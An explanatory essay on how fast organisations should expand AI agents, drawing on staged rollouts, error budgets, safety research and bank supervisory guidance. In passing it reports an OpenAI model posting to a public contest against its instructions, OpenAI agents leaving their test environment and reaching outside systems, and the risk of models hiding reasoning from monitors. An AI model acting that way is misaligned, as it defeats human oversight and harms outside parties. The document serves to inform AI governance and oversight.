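Suppose a retailer receives 1,000 refund requests an hour, and a new version of its agent wrongly rejects one in five. At full release, it would wrongly reject 200 an hour. The table compares two ways of finding the fault. In the first, the automatic comparison catches it after five hours at either size of release. In the second, the retailer investigates only after ten complaints, and one in ten wrongly rejected customers complains. In every case, finding someone with the authority to turn the agent off takes another two hours.

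| How the retailer finds the fault | Share exposed | Hours to detection | Wrong rejections by detection | Wrong rejections in the next two hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic comparison | 1% | 5 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Automatic comparison | 100% | 5 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 |
| Ten complaints | 1% | 50 | 100 | 4 | 104 |
| Ten complaints | 100% | 0.5 | 100 | 400 | 500 |

With the automatic comparison, the small release causes a hundredth as much harm as the larger one. But if the retailer waits for complaints, 100 customers are harmed before it detects the problem, whatever the size of the release, because a smaller release also produces complaints more slowly. The small release then reduces harm only during the time the retailer takes to turn the agent off, so with instant rollback the two totals would be the same.

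The share exposed must also account for what the agent can access. An agent that serves 1% of customers but can edit the whole customer database puts every customer at risk. For a service with 100 million users, even 1% is a million people.

### Failures that give no signal

The comparison can find only failures that affect something it measures. Suppose a company uses an agent to screen job applications, and the agent rejects good candidates who have unusual careers. The company sees how well its new employees perform but never learns how the rejected candidates would have done, so the agent could run for years without triggering a rollback, whether it screens 1% of applications or all of them.

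Supporters of early deployment can reply that the company should look for silent failures. Experts could review a random sample of rejections, or the company could interview some candidates the agent turned down. These checks work when an expert can recognise the right answer at a reasonable cost, but less well when the answer takes years to emerge, as with pension advice, or when the failure is too rare to appear in the sample.

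Another reply is OpenAI's monitoring of whole sequences of actions, which can find problems that no single action reveals but still depends on having evidence to examine. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said that reading a model's written reasoning may become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without showing it.

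Because some failures are silent, it is important to decide what should happen when nobody finds a problem. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the company's statement of principles leans towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI also promises in the statement to act before risks fully materialise, which partly answers his objection. In any staged rollout, a company can similarly widen a release automatically unless a problem is detected, or require positive evidence of safety at each step. Under the first rule, a pilot with no detected problems would lead to a wider release even if it was too small to reveal much.

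### Harm that a rollback cannot undo

Rollback restores the old software but does not undo the agent's past actions. The retailer can find the customers it wrongly rejected and pay them, which is much easier with 14 people than with 1,400. But it cannot take back confidential data that strangers have already copied.

In a mild example, OpenAI's long-running model went against its instructions and posted an improvement to a public contest on training small language models. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The information was harmless, but if it had been a trade secret, OpenAI could not have taken it back. The model was in limited internal use at the time, but having few users did not stop the post from reaching people outside the company.

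For actions that a company can identify in advance, such as payments or deletions, supporters sensibly suggest letting the agent draft them while the company keeps the power to carry them out until it knows more. Supporters also make exceptions for the gravest dangers. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'* that Altman wants protection against "really catastrophic risks" but would not give up the benefits of AI to prevent every scam or hack.

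The weakness of this reply is that it requires someone to recognise a catastrophic or irreversible failure before it happens, while the argument for early deployment assumes that people often cannot foresee how a system will fail. Its supporters can say without contradiction that people foresee the size of a danger better than its details. A bank may not know how a payment agent will go wrong, but it knows the most that the agent can transfer. Knowing that limit helps when permissions cap the damage, but much less when an agent can find routes that nobody knew it had.

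Robinson argued that current tests cannot guarantee safe behaviour after deployment. OpenAI gives the same reason for learning from use, but Robinson drew the opposite conclusion. He thought that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", whose consequences could become far greater as models improve. He wanted AI laboratories to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. The disagreement is mainly about whether an organisation can survive the first example of a new kind of failure. Robinson's standard would be excessive for a system that might wrongly reject a refund, because an organisation can survive that mistake. It is much less clear that an organisation could survive its agent breaking into other companies' systems.

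### People who did not agree to the test

A staged rollout reduces the number of people a fault can harm, but the company still chooses who they are, and the retailer's 1% did not volunteer. Asking for volunteers would be fairer but would make the comparison less informative, since people who agree to try a new agent may differ from other customers. The retailer could start with its own employees. When it moves to 1% of customers, it would cost little to tell them which version they are using, let them ask for a person instead, and compensate anyone the agent harms.

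Altman defends the wider trade-off by arguing that people will do "orders of magnitude more" good with AI than bad. Even if he is right about the total, the people who benefit may not be the ones who are harmed. The New Republic's *Why Are We Paying So Much Attention to Sam Altman?* objects that he and other executives have a financial interest in how they weigh the benefits against the harms. That interest is a reason for someone else to check their judgement, though it doesn't make the judgement wrong.

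OpenAI has also argued that early release gives the public more influence. *Our approach to AI safety* says that everyone affected by AI should have a significant say in its development, and that first-hand experience has made public discussion more effective. People do find it easier to judge a system they have used. But they get this influence after the release, when they can complain about the system but it is too late to ask for their agreement beforehand.

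People outside the rollout have even less say. Customers can sometimes leave a company whose agents they distrust, but Hugging Face had no choice about the agents that entered its systems. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to contain experimental systems adequately. OpenAI disputes the allegations. After the incident, it also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, which few companies could do.

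## The case for expanding only as fast as controls allow

People who believe that controls should set the pace want a company to do such security work before it expands, not after an incident. They think an organisation should add AI uses, users and permissions only as fast as it can show that it can still check, stop and repair what the systems do. They accept that nobody can foresee every failure, but they worry mainly that an organisation under ordinary commercial pressure uses up its margin of safety without noticing, and may discover that its controls were too weak only after a serious accident.

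### How ordinary pressure erodes safety

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued that looking for the person who broke a rule, as accident investigators often do, explains little. People at work hardly ever follow rules to the letter, so an investigator can find a broken rule after almost any accident. Rasmussen asked instead what pushes a whole organisation in one direction.

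Jens Rasmussen pictured the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt past the first, staff have more work than they can bear past the second, and the work is no longer safe past the third. Managers cut costs to stay away from bankruptcy, and workers find easier methods to stay away from overload. Both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary. Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, a summary of Rasmussen's article, likens people's everyday adjustments to Brownian motion, the random jiggling of particles in a liquid. Each adjustment makes sense to the person who makes it, but steady pressure causes the adjustments to drift towards danger.

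Accountants can see losses building up, and tired employees complain, but the safety boundary is much harder to see, especially where an organisation has several layers of protection. If an insurer's agents produce 100 wrong payments a year and three separate checks each catch 90% of the errors that reach them, one wrong payment gets through every ten years. If staff stop doing one of the checks, one gets through every year. The risk has grown tenfold, but nobody sees any difference for months, and the staff have saved a third of the checking work. They may then conclude that a second check is unnecessary too.

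Rasmussen believed that major accidents of his time, such as the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off Zeebrugge in 1987, came more from this kind of gradual drift than from unrelated errors that happened to coincide. His model does not predict how fast an organisation will drift, and drift is easier to trace after an accident than before one. But the software company that He and colleagues studied had both of the pressures Rasmussen described, with a target of doubling output and overloaded reviewers.

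Rasmussen also doubted that a wider safety margin would last, because the same pressures would use it up. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. An insurer that hires ten more reviewers may therefore gain little if its managers respond by adding another thousand agents. It also needs to measure how close the reviewers are to their limit.

Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, studied the same pressure in individual decisions. In *The ETTO Principle* (2009), he called it the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. People rarely have time to be both quick and thorough, so they trade one for the other, and the result is usually fine. He argued that the habits that cause an accident are the same ones that get the work done on other days. He did not think people should always be thorough. Hounsgaard (2018), in a presentation on the principle, explains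 that someone who spends too long thinking may have too little time left to act. For example, a reviewer who studies one refund all morning keeps dozens of other customers waiting.

Hollnagel listed the things people tell themselves when they choose speed. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, which applies the list to hospitals, includes "It looks fine" and "It normally works". It also includes the beliefs that somebody else has already checked the work and that somebody else will check it later. These two matter especially for AI oversight, where a monitor, a reviewer and a manager may all examine the same action. If a careful reviewer catches 80% of faults, 20% get through. If the company pays for a second reviewer, but the two rely on each other and each catches only half the faults, 25% get through.

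### Safety as a control loop

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives a more exact way to describe what an organisation loses as it expands. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a team or software, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller also needs a model of the process, meaning an up-to-date understanding of its state and how it will respond. The table applies this to the invented insurer before and after its expansion.

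| What the reviewers need | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| A current model of the process | They know what all five agents do | Managers have given many agents access to new systems, but the register still lists them as claims sorters |
| Feedback | They check every action | They check 2% of actions, some of them days late |
| Power to act | They can switch off any agent | Dozens of agents share a login, so switching off one also halts the others, including some that make urgent payments |

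Each of these can fail while the other two still work. A reviewer may know what an agent is doing wrong but hesitate to stop it, because people waiting for emergency housing would not get their money. Another may have full power to stop an agent and plenty of logs, but misread the logs because the supplier replaced the underlying model last week.

Leveson's approach also covers accidents in which nothing breaks. Suppose the insurer has one agent that pays a claim as soon as an adjuster approves it, and another that pays any approved claim that is overdue. Both work as designed, but when an adjuster approves a claim late, both pay it. A reviewer who checks each payment separately will find it correct. To catch the fault, someone has to look at both agents together, and 500 agents form 124,750 possible pairs. Few of those pairs handle the same claims, but the company has to know which ones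 do.

Companies may struggle to give reviewers the tools they need to oversee AI agents if developers do not build those tools in. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the design of current agents hinders effective oversight. Developers and policymakers tell users to audit the output and check for mistakes, but users have almost none of the mechanisms they need to do so. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to treat the needs of human overseers as equally important to an agent's abilities. Their position paper draws on earlier research into automation and does not measure how much improved designs would help. If they are right, though, hiring more reviewers will add less governance capacity than a company expects.

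### What high-reliability organisations do

Some organisations run very dangerous operations for years with few serious accidents. In the 1980s, University of California, Berkeley researchers Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts set out to learn how by studying air traffic control, the Diablo Canyon nuclear power station and, most famously, US Navy aircraft carriers. On a carrier, the crew launches and lands jets on a short, crowded deck, close to fuel and weapons, and many of the sailors are barely out of school.

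*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin and colleagues, 1987) describes an aircraft carrier crew that checked itself constantly. During landings, people across the ship listened to several communication channels at once and spoke up if something sounded wrong. The Navy kept spare parts and gave people overlapping jobs so that they could cover for one another. Officers gave orders by rank in quiet periods, but when flying was busy, whoever knew the task best made the decisions. Even the most junior sailor on deck had a duty to stop flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior first, and the Navy did not punish sailors who did so by mistake.

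Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe drew five habits from this kind of research in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). Reliable organisations treat small failures as signs of a larger problem, distrust simple explanations, watch closely how people actually do the work, and prepare to recover from errors. In an emergency, they let the person with the most relevant knowledge decide, regardless of rank. A company could quickly apply some of this to AI, for instance by investigating a wrong refund of $5 as carefully as one of $5,000, since the same fault may have caused both.

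The conditions behind the habits are harder to copy. The Navy pays for people it does not need on a quiet day, and it trains a crew at length before deployment. Its technology is also stable. When the researchers came aboard, carriers had used steam catapults and angled decks for about 30 years. Sailors came and went constantly, but each new one could learn a procedure that had changed little. A company expanding its use of AI usually keeps much the same staff while the technology changes every few months. A reviewer's knowledge of an agent's typical mistakes may be out of date after the next model update. A carrier crew also sees a bad landing at once, whereas a company may never find out that its agent rejected a good job applicant.

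The Berkeley group chose organisations with good safety records and looked for what they had in common, but organisations that had accidents may have had the same habits. Roberts suggested calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not, but counting those occasions takes a lot of judgement. The sociologist Charles Perrow rejected the optimistic reading and argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. At most, the carrier studies show that an organisation can do fast and dangerous work reliably once it has built up its controls over decades. They give no reason to think that a company can acquire such controls during a six-month rollout.

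### A procedure for setting the pace

None of these researchers wrote a rule for how many AI agents a company may add, but their ideas suggest a procedure. It begins by sorting uses according to how much harm a mistake would do and how easily the company could reverse it. What matters here is what the agent can do, and a simple agent can be the more dangerous one. The OCC (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, points out that a basic rule-following agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. For the insurer, the sorting might look like this:

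| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harm | Sorting claims: reviewers check 5% of actions afterwards | Sending routine letters: reviewers check 10% before they go out |
| Serious harm | Putting a claim on hold: reviewers check every case the same day | Paying a large claim: a reviewer approves every payment first |

The company then sets a maximum review load. The insurer's four reviewers can together check 400 actions a day. If it plans to use only 80% of that, because queues lengthen sharply near full capacity, it has 320 checks a day. With each agent taking 40 actions a day, a sorting agent needs two checks and a payment agent needs 40. The insurer can therefore run 160 sorting agents, eight payment agents, or a mixture such as 80 sorting agents and four payment agents. A fifth reviewer would add 80 checks a day, enough for two more payment agents.

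Under this limit, a manager who wants a ninth payment agent has to find the money for another reviewer first, or give up some sorting agents, instead of leaving other people to deal with the extra reviewing. However, a manager can get round the limit by reducing the share of actions that reviewers check. Cutting the sample for sorting agents from 5% to 2.5% would make room for twice as many sorting agents. The company therefore also needs to know whether the checking works.

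A company can estimate how often its reviewers catch errors by running seeded-error tests, which plant known errors among the real cases. Someone has to keep a list of the planted cases and make sure that a fake payment never leaves the company, even if a reviewer approves it. The company also needs to plant enough cases to get a precise estimate. If reviewers catch 18 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If they catch 180 out of 200, the range narrows to between 85% and 94%.

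*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study that resembles such a test. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI system that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) said without prompting that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly. One group had to form its own opinion before seeing the AI's answer, a common suggestion for keeping reviewers alert. In the last stage, that group's accuracy was 52%, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first.

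The study tested a single skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and few real systems fail so abruptly. Even so, a company should not assume that its reviewers will notice and report when an agent's performance declines. It should also test any technique for keeping reviewers alert before using it to justify adding agents.

Next, the company names the people who can stop each system, with at least one of them on duty whenever it runs. The carrier rule is a good model. Anyone who sees a danger can halt the agent at once, but restarting it needs a manager's permission. The company should also rehearse the halt, because a switch that worked with five agents may not work with 500. Executives remain responsible even after they name these people. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of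 England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, put more weight on keeping overall accountability than on having a person in the loop.

The company expands only if the measures hold. The insurer could double its sorting agents after four weeks in which no case waited more than a day, reviewers caught at least 85% of planted faults, every rehearsed halt took less than 15 minutes, and the agents in the network logs matched those on the register. If any measure fails, the insurer adds no agents until that measure recovers. If the catch rate falls below, say, 70%, the insurer removes some agents. Many staged rollouts instead expand by default unless someone intervenes.

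All these thresholds are invented, and nobody has tested which ones would keep an insurer safe. They are also subject to the pressures that Rasmussen and Hollnagel described. A manager who misses the 85% target by one point will be tempted to call the result good enough for now. The company can make that harder by writing down the thresholds before the trial begins and letting only people who do not gain from the expansion change them.

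### Error budgets

Software engineers have a well-tested way to settle such arguments in advance. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes how engineers at Google tried to end a standing quarrel between developers, who wanted to release new features, and the teams who had to keep the service running. They agreed on a target for reliability and treated the permitted failure as a budget. If the target is 99.9%, the service may fail for 43.2 of the 43,200 minutes in a 30-day period. A faulty release that takes the service down for 20 minutes leaves 23.2 minutes. Once the budget is used up, the developers stop releasing new features and work on reliability until the service is back within its target.

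The budget limits caution as well as haste. A team that has used only five of its 43.2 minutes can release faster and take more risks, and nobody can block it just because a failure is possible. People can therefore want controls to set the pace without demanding that nothing ever goes wrong.

The online shop described earlier could set a similar budget. Its agent issues 120 refunds an hour, or 86,400 in 30 days, at an average of $50 each. A target of 99.9% correct would allow 86 wrong refunds in that period, worth about $4,300. The fault described earlier caused 24 wrong refunds an hour, which would use up the month's budget in 3.6 hours. The shop stopped the agent after 43 wrong refunds, half the budget, when its reviewer was lightly loaded, but after 610, about seven times the budget, when the reviewer was close to capacity. The shop therefore cannot keep to this target unless it also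 limits its reviewer's load.

An error budget is harder to run for an AI agent than for a website, partly because the errors are harder to see. Engineers usually know within minutes that a website is down, but a wrong refund looks like any other until someone checks it, so the shop has to estimate the number of wrong refunds from a sample. If it checks 1,000 refunds a month and the agent is on target, it should find one error on average. But if the agent is making twice as many errors as the target allows, there is a 41% chance that the sample will contain one error or none, and the shop will wrongly think the agent is on target. Checking 10,000 refunds would give a much clearer answer, but it would keep about five reviewers busy all month if each checked 100 a day.

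A percentage target also allows more harm as use grows. If the shop expands to ten times as many refunds, a 99.9% target permits 864 wrong ones. To keep the number at 86, the agent would need to reach 99.99%. A shop that wants expansion to depend on better controls should therefore set the budget as a number of errors or a sum of money. It should also keep some failures out of the budget. A $50,000 refund to a fraudster would count as one error among 86,400 refunds, but it should stop the agent immediately.

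Freezing new releases does little if the agent already in use is the problem, so when the budget runs out, the shop has to restrict the agent itself. It could let the agent draft refunds and have people send them, but at 2,880 refunds a day that would take about 29 people. It might be cheaper to return to an older, simpler system or to let the agent handle only refunds below $20. The shop needs to choose and test a fallback before it expands, because it may not be able to hire 29 people on the day it needs them.

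### How bank supervisors apply the idea

Banks have worked under a version of this approach for years. They use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. In 2011, US regulators published guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced that guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

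Under the revised guidance, a bank generally validates a model before first using it. If it urgently needs the model sooner, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely until validation is complete. The amount of scrutiny depends on the model's materiality, which combines how much of the business it affects and how important its purpose is. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing in the bank to get things changed. Banks should assess the risk of their models together as well as individually, because several may share the same data or assumptions. The insurer's hundreds of copied agents would raise the same concern.

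However, the new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI because regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving", although they still expect banks to decide on suitable controls for them. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank will not face criticism solely for ignoring it. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. In its bulletin on the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC said the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

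In November the OCC filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. The title is the federal government's new term for AI in general. The main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure grow. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the level of human involvement may depend on the agent's autonomy, how many actions it takes, and how consequential and reversible those actions are.

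National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* describes four illustrative risk tiers, from tools that people fully control to partly or fully autonomous systems that could seriously harm customers. The OCC suggests that reviewers may need the capacity and authority to halt an action, and it warns that large numbers of approvals can undermine their oversight. For agents, it mentions rate limits, kill switches and tested fallbacks, which would all fit the procedure above.

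The framework does not set a pace for expansion, though. It creates no new requirements and assigns no fixed controls to any tier. It also sets no maximum workload for reviewers, so an examiner can ask a bank whether its reviewers have enough time but has no number to compare the answer with. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the framework's language is largely permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

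Other supervisors are asking similar questions. US regulators have asked banks how they limit, monitor and shut down AI agents, according to a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026). The umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has published its own questions and risk tiers (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

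The FDIC appears keen not to slow banks down too much. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the agency has asked how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from properly controlled experiments. This is hard for any supervisor who sees a bank only occasionally, because a limited trial and a careless rollout can look much the same on paper. The difference is whether anyone measures the results and would stop if they were bad.

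### Slow boards and unpredictable agents

Many engineers would object that this procedure will turn into review by committee. A board that meets once a month and reads forms about systems it has never used can delay work without finding many faults. Forsgren, Humble and Kim reported in *Accelerate* that software teams who needed outside approval for changes worked more slowly and had no fewer failed changes. Delay can also make changes riskier, because teams that wait a month for a decision will save up their changes and release them together.

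This is a good argument against sending every decision to the same board. Tiers are meant to avoid that, since most uses need very little approval. At two working days each, the insurer's 495 approvals would have taken 990 days. If 396 of those agents only sort claims, and registering each one and limiting its access takes an hour, the reviewers need about 50 days for them and 198 days for the other 99. That cuts the total by three-quarters and lets the reviewers spend their time on the agents that move money. Many of the remaining controls, such as spending caps and error budgets, apply automatically, so a manager who stays within them does not need to ask anyone.

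However, the saving depends on classifying the agents correctly. Managers who want a quick decision have a reason to describe a payment agent as a sorting agent. Software can check the description against the agent's actual access, but someone still has to decide what counts as minor harm.

The objection that nobody can fully assess a broad-purpose agent in advance is harder to answer. A credit-scoring model turns a fixed set of data into a number, so a bank can compare its predictions with what borrowers later did. An agent that reads email, writes code and uses other software can do far more things than anyone could test. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often do not agree on how to describe the failures of even a single agent, let alone on how to measure their frequency. An assessment may also go out of date quickly. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And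 Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough when it changes with each new model or prompt.

Supporters reply that a company can assess an agent's permissions even if it cannot assess everything the agent might do with them. Mayer Brown gives the example of a customer-service agent that may answer questions and schedule appointments but not waive fees or issue refunds. The company can test those limits by trying to make the agent cross them. If the agent later needs to issue refunds, the company assesses that one permission. Mayer Brown also reports that the OCC would let a bank treat any action outside the approved purpose as a failure of control, even when the result looks reasonable.

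Permissions can still combine in unexpected ways. An agent that can both read customer records and send email can send a customer's records to a stranger, though it would be fairly safe if it could not send anything out or had no access to confidential information. Ten permissions make 45 pairs and 20 make 190, so the work of assessing an agent grows much faster than its list of permissions. The company can keep the list short by using several narrow agents instead of one broad one, but then it must watch what they pass to each other.

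An agent may also reach systems that nobody meant to give it access to, as OpenAI's agents did when they left their test environment. Testing a list of permissions cannot show how well it will stop an agent from getting around it. The company could ask skilled attackers, human or AI, to try to break out, but their failure would not prove that there was no way out. A company that strictly expanded only as fast as its controls allowed would give such an agent very little authority until it had better evidence, which might take a long time.

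## The case for limiting what is handed to AI systems at all

Some people would withhold that authority permanently. They think certain AI systems will eventually have serious accidents however well a company manages them, because the danger comes from how the system's parts interact. They don't object to fast expansion in harmless uses, but they don't believe better controls can make every use safe. Much of their reasoning comes from Charles Perrow, the sociologist who rejected the optimistic reading of the aircraft carrier studies.

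### Complexity and coupling

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In his encyclopaedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, he attributes the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by doing what they had learned in training. Over half of the reactor core melted. The rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

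Perrow described systems along two dimensions. The first is interactive complexity, the extent to which parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. Perrow called systems with little of it linear. An assembly line is linear because a fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one has more interactive complexity.

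The second dimension is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects others, the steps have a fixed order, and there is little slack. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, because people can understand why it broke but cannot contain the water. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another lecturer can take an absent colleague's class and the dean can reverse a bad decision next term.

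Complexity makes surprises likely because small failures can combine in many ways. Suppose each dangerous combination has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on any given day. A system with ten such combinations would go about 270 years between surprises on average, while a system with 10,000 would go 100 days. Engineers can remove the combinations they think of, but they cannot list all 10,000. People usually have time to work out what is happening if the system is loosely coupled, but in a tightly coupled system the damage spreads before they can. Perrow called the result a normal accident because the possibility is built into the system, even if the accident is very rare.

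Managers of such a system also face a dilemma, because failures that spread fast need an immediate response from the centre, while unfamiliar failures need judgement by the people closest to the work. Perrow saw no clear solution except a costly redesign. A company that can halt 500 agents from one control room may stop the damage quickly but leave dozens of half-finished changes that only local staff know how to complete.

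### Three AI uses on Perrow's grid

Three common uses of AI differ on Perrow's criteria. The network of agents in the table has write access to production systems, so it can change the live software and databases the company runs on.

| | Drafting assistant | Refund agent | Network of agents with write access |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the parts interact | One draft goes to one person | One request leads to one payment | Agents edit the same code and data, and act on each other's output |
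| What people can see | The whole draft | Payment records and complaints | Logs, and summaries that the agents write |
| How long the work can wait | Days | Hours or days, if the shop holds payments | Sometimes only seconds, because other systems use the new data at once |
| Place on the grid | Linear and loose | Mostly linear, fairly tight | Complex and tight |

The refund agent resembles the dam. Its faults are simple once someone finds them, but the money leaves quickly.

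A network of AI agents can cause an accident even when every part follows its instructions. An online shop might have one agent that archives product records nobody has changed for a year, a second that counts stock and treats a missing record as zero, and a third that orders whatever has run out. One night the first agent archives 3,000 records, and the third starts to order 3,000 products that are already in the warehouse. The stock agent detects the mismatch and begins to restore the records, but a monitor that limits unusual bursts of editing shuts it down. If the whole sequence takes ten minutes, the suppliers have the orders before anyone wakes up, whereas a buyer would notice the absurd orders if each step took a day.

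A product's place on the grid depends on what it is connected to. If the company lets the drafting assistant read incoming mail and send its own replies, the assistant may start exchanging messages with another company's assistant. The use would then no longer be linear or loosely coupled.

### When safeguards add to the danger

The shop's monitor was a safeguard, but it made the accident worse. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that extra warnings and safeguards make a system more complex and can create new kinds of accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a physical example at a Michigan reactor in 1966. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

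Backups also protect less than they seem to when they share a weakness. Two monitors that each miss one harmful action in 100 would together miss one in 10,000 if their misses were unrelated. If a tenth of each monitor's misses have a cause that makes both fail, they would together miss about one in 900. A company that uses the same AI model for its agents and for the monitors that check them should expect some of their failures to share a cause.

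The political scientist Scott Sagan looked for such effects in the US military's handling of nuclear weapons. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he compared Perrow's theory with the more hopeful theory of high-reliability organisations and found that Perrow's explained the record better. One of his cases, which he retells in Racket's *The Duluth, Minnesota, Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War*, took place during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A guard at an air base in Duluth shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and the base raised an alarm that put other bases on alert for intruders. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake set off the klaxon that signalled a Soviet attack.

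Sagan also wrote, in the conference abstract *Limits of safety*, that the narrow interests of an organisation's members limit what it learns from accidents and near-accidents. Secrecy makes this worse. Blair (2014), reviewing Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, mentions a document listing at least 1,200 US nuclear weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, including 32 serious accidents. The engineers responsible for weapon safety and the people who handled the weapons often lacked the information needed to make them less dangerous. Companies have a milder version of this problem. A team whose agent causes an incident may fix the fault quietly to avoid losing the agent, so other teams running copies never hear about it.

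None of those 1,200 weapons produced a full-scale nuclear explosion on US soil. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* credits at least some of the safety systems with preventing a detonation. Sagan's cases show that safeguards can create danger, but not that the arsenal would have been safer without them.

### How exceptions become the standard

The sociologist Diane Vaughan identified a less obvious way that organisations fail to learn. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examined why NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 despite a known weakness in the rubber O-rings that sealed its booster rockets. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises what happened. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals on earlier flights, but each time the shuttle returned safely, NASA took this as evidence that the erosion was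 acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against flying in the forecast cold, but they were expected to prove that the launch was unsafe, and managers overruled them. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a safety standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard, from which they then depart again. Jens Rasmussen's account of drift explains what pushes people towards danger, while Vaughan's explains why they don't feel they are taking risks. The managers who approved the launch were competent, followed NASA's procedures and believed it was safe.

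A record without failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose a company requires a person to approve every change its AI agents make to live software, but a team skips the approval on a busy evening. If skipping it causes a serious failure one time in 500, the team has about a 90% chance of skipping it 50 times without a serious failure. By then the approval will look like a formality, and someone may propose dropping it for larger changes too.

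Barkett and colleagues argue that AI laboratories show the same pattern, with strong pressure to release models, reassurance from past releases, poor communication between safety staff and leaders, and weak outside oversight. They concede that the evidence also fits organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. They suggest checking whether laboratories revise their safety policies in response to new safety findings, which would indicate learning, or in response to competitors. This test would be useful, but they have not carried it out.

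Vaughan's finding gives people who want to limit AI's authority a reason to prefer technical limits to procedural ones. A tired team can skip an approval, but an agent cannot delete a database it has no access to. Technical limits can still erode, because a manager can always grant the access later and may be tempted to do so after a year without incidents.

### Whether people can stay fit to oversee

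More recently, Mitchell and colleagues claimed in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the people who are supposed to catch an agent's failures become less able to do so. They build on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared in the rare emergency when the machine needs help.

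The paper cites research in which people who relied on automated systems became less skilled or less vigilant, and a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker brain connectivity. It also cites programmers who struggle to stay focused on what their agents do. This evidence makes the argument plausible, but brain activity during essay writing is weak evidence of whether a reviewer will miss a bad payment. Following the same reviewers for months and testing them with planted faults would provide stronger evidence.

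Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour agents that write confident summaries and simple plans, making later reviews even shallower. The paper does not test whether this happens.

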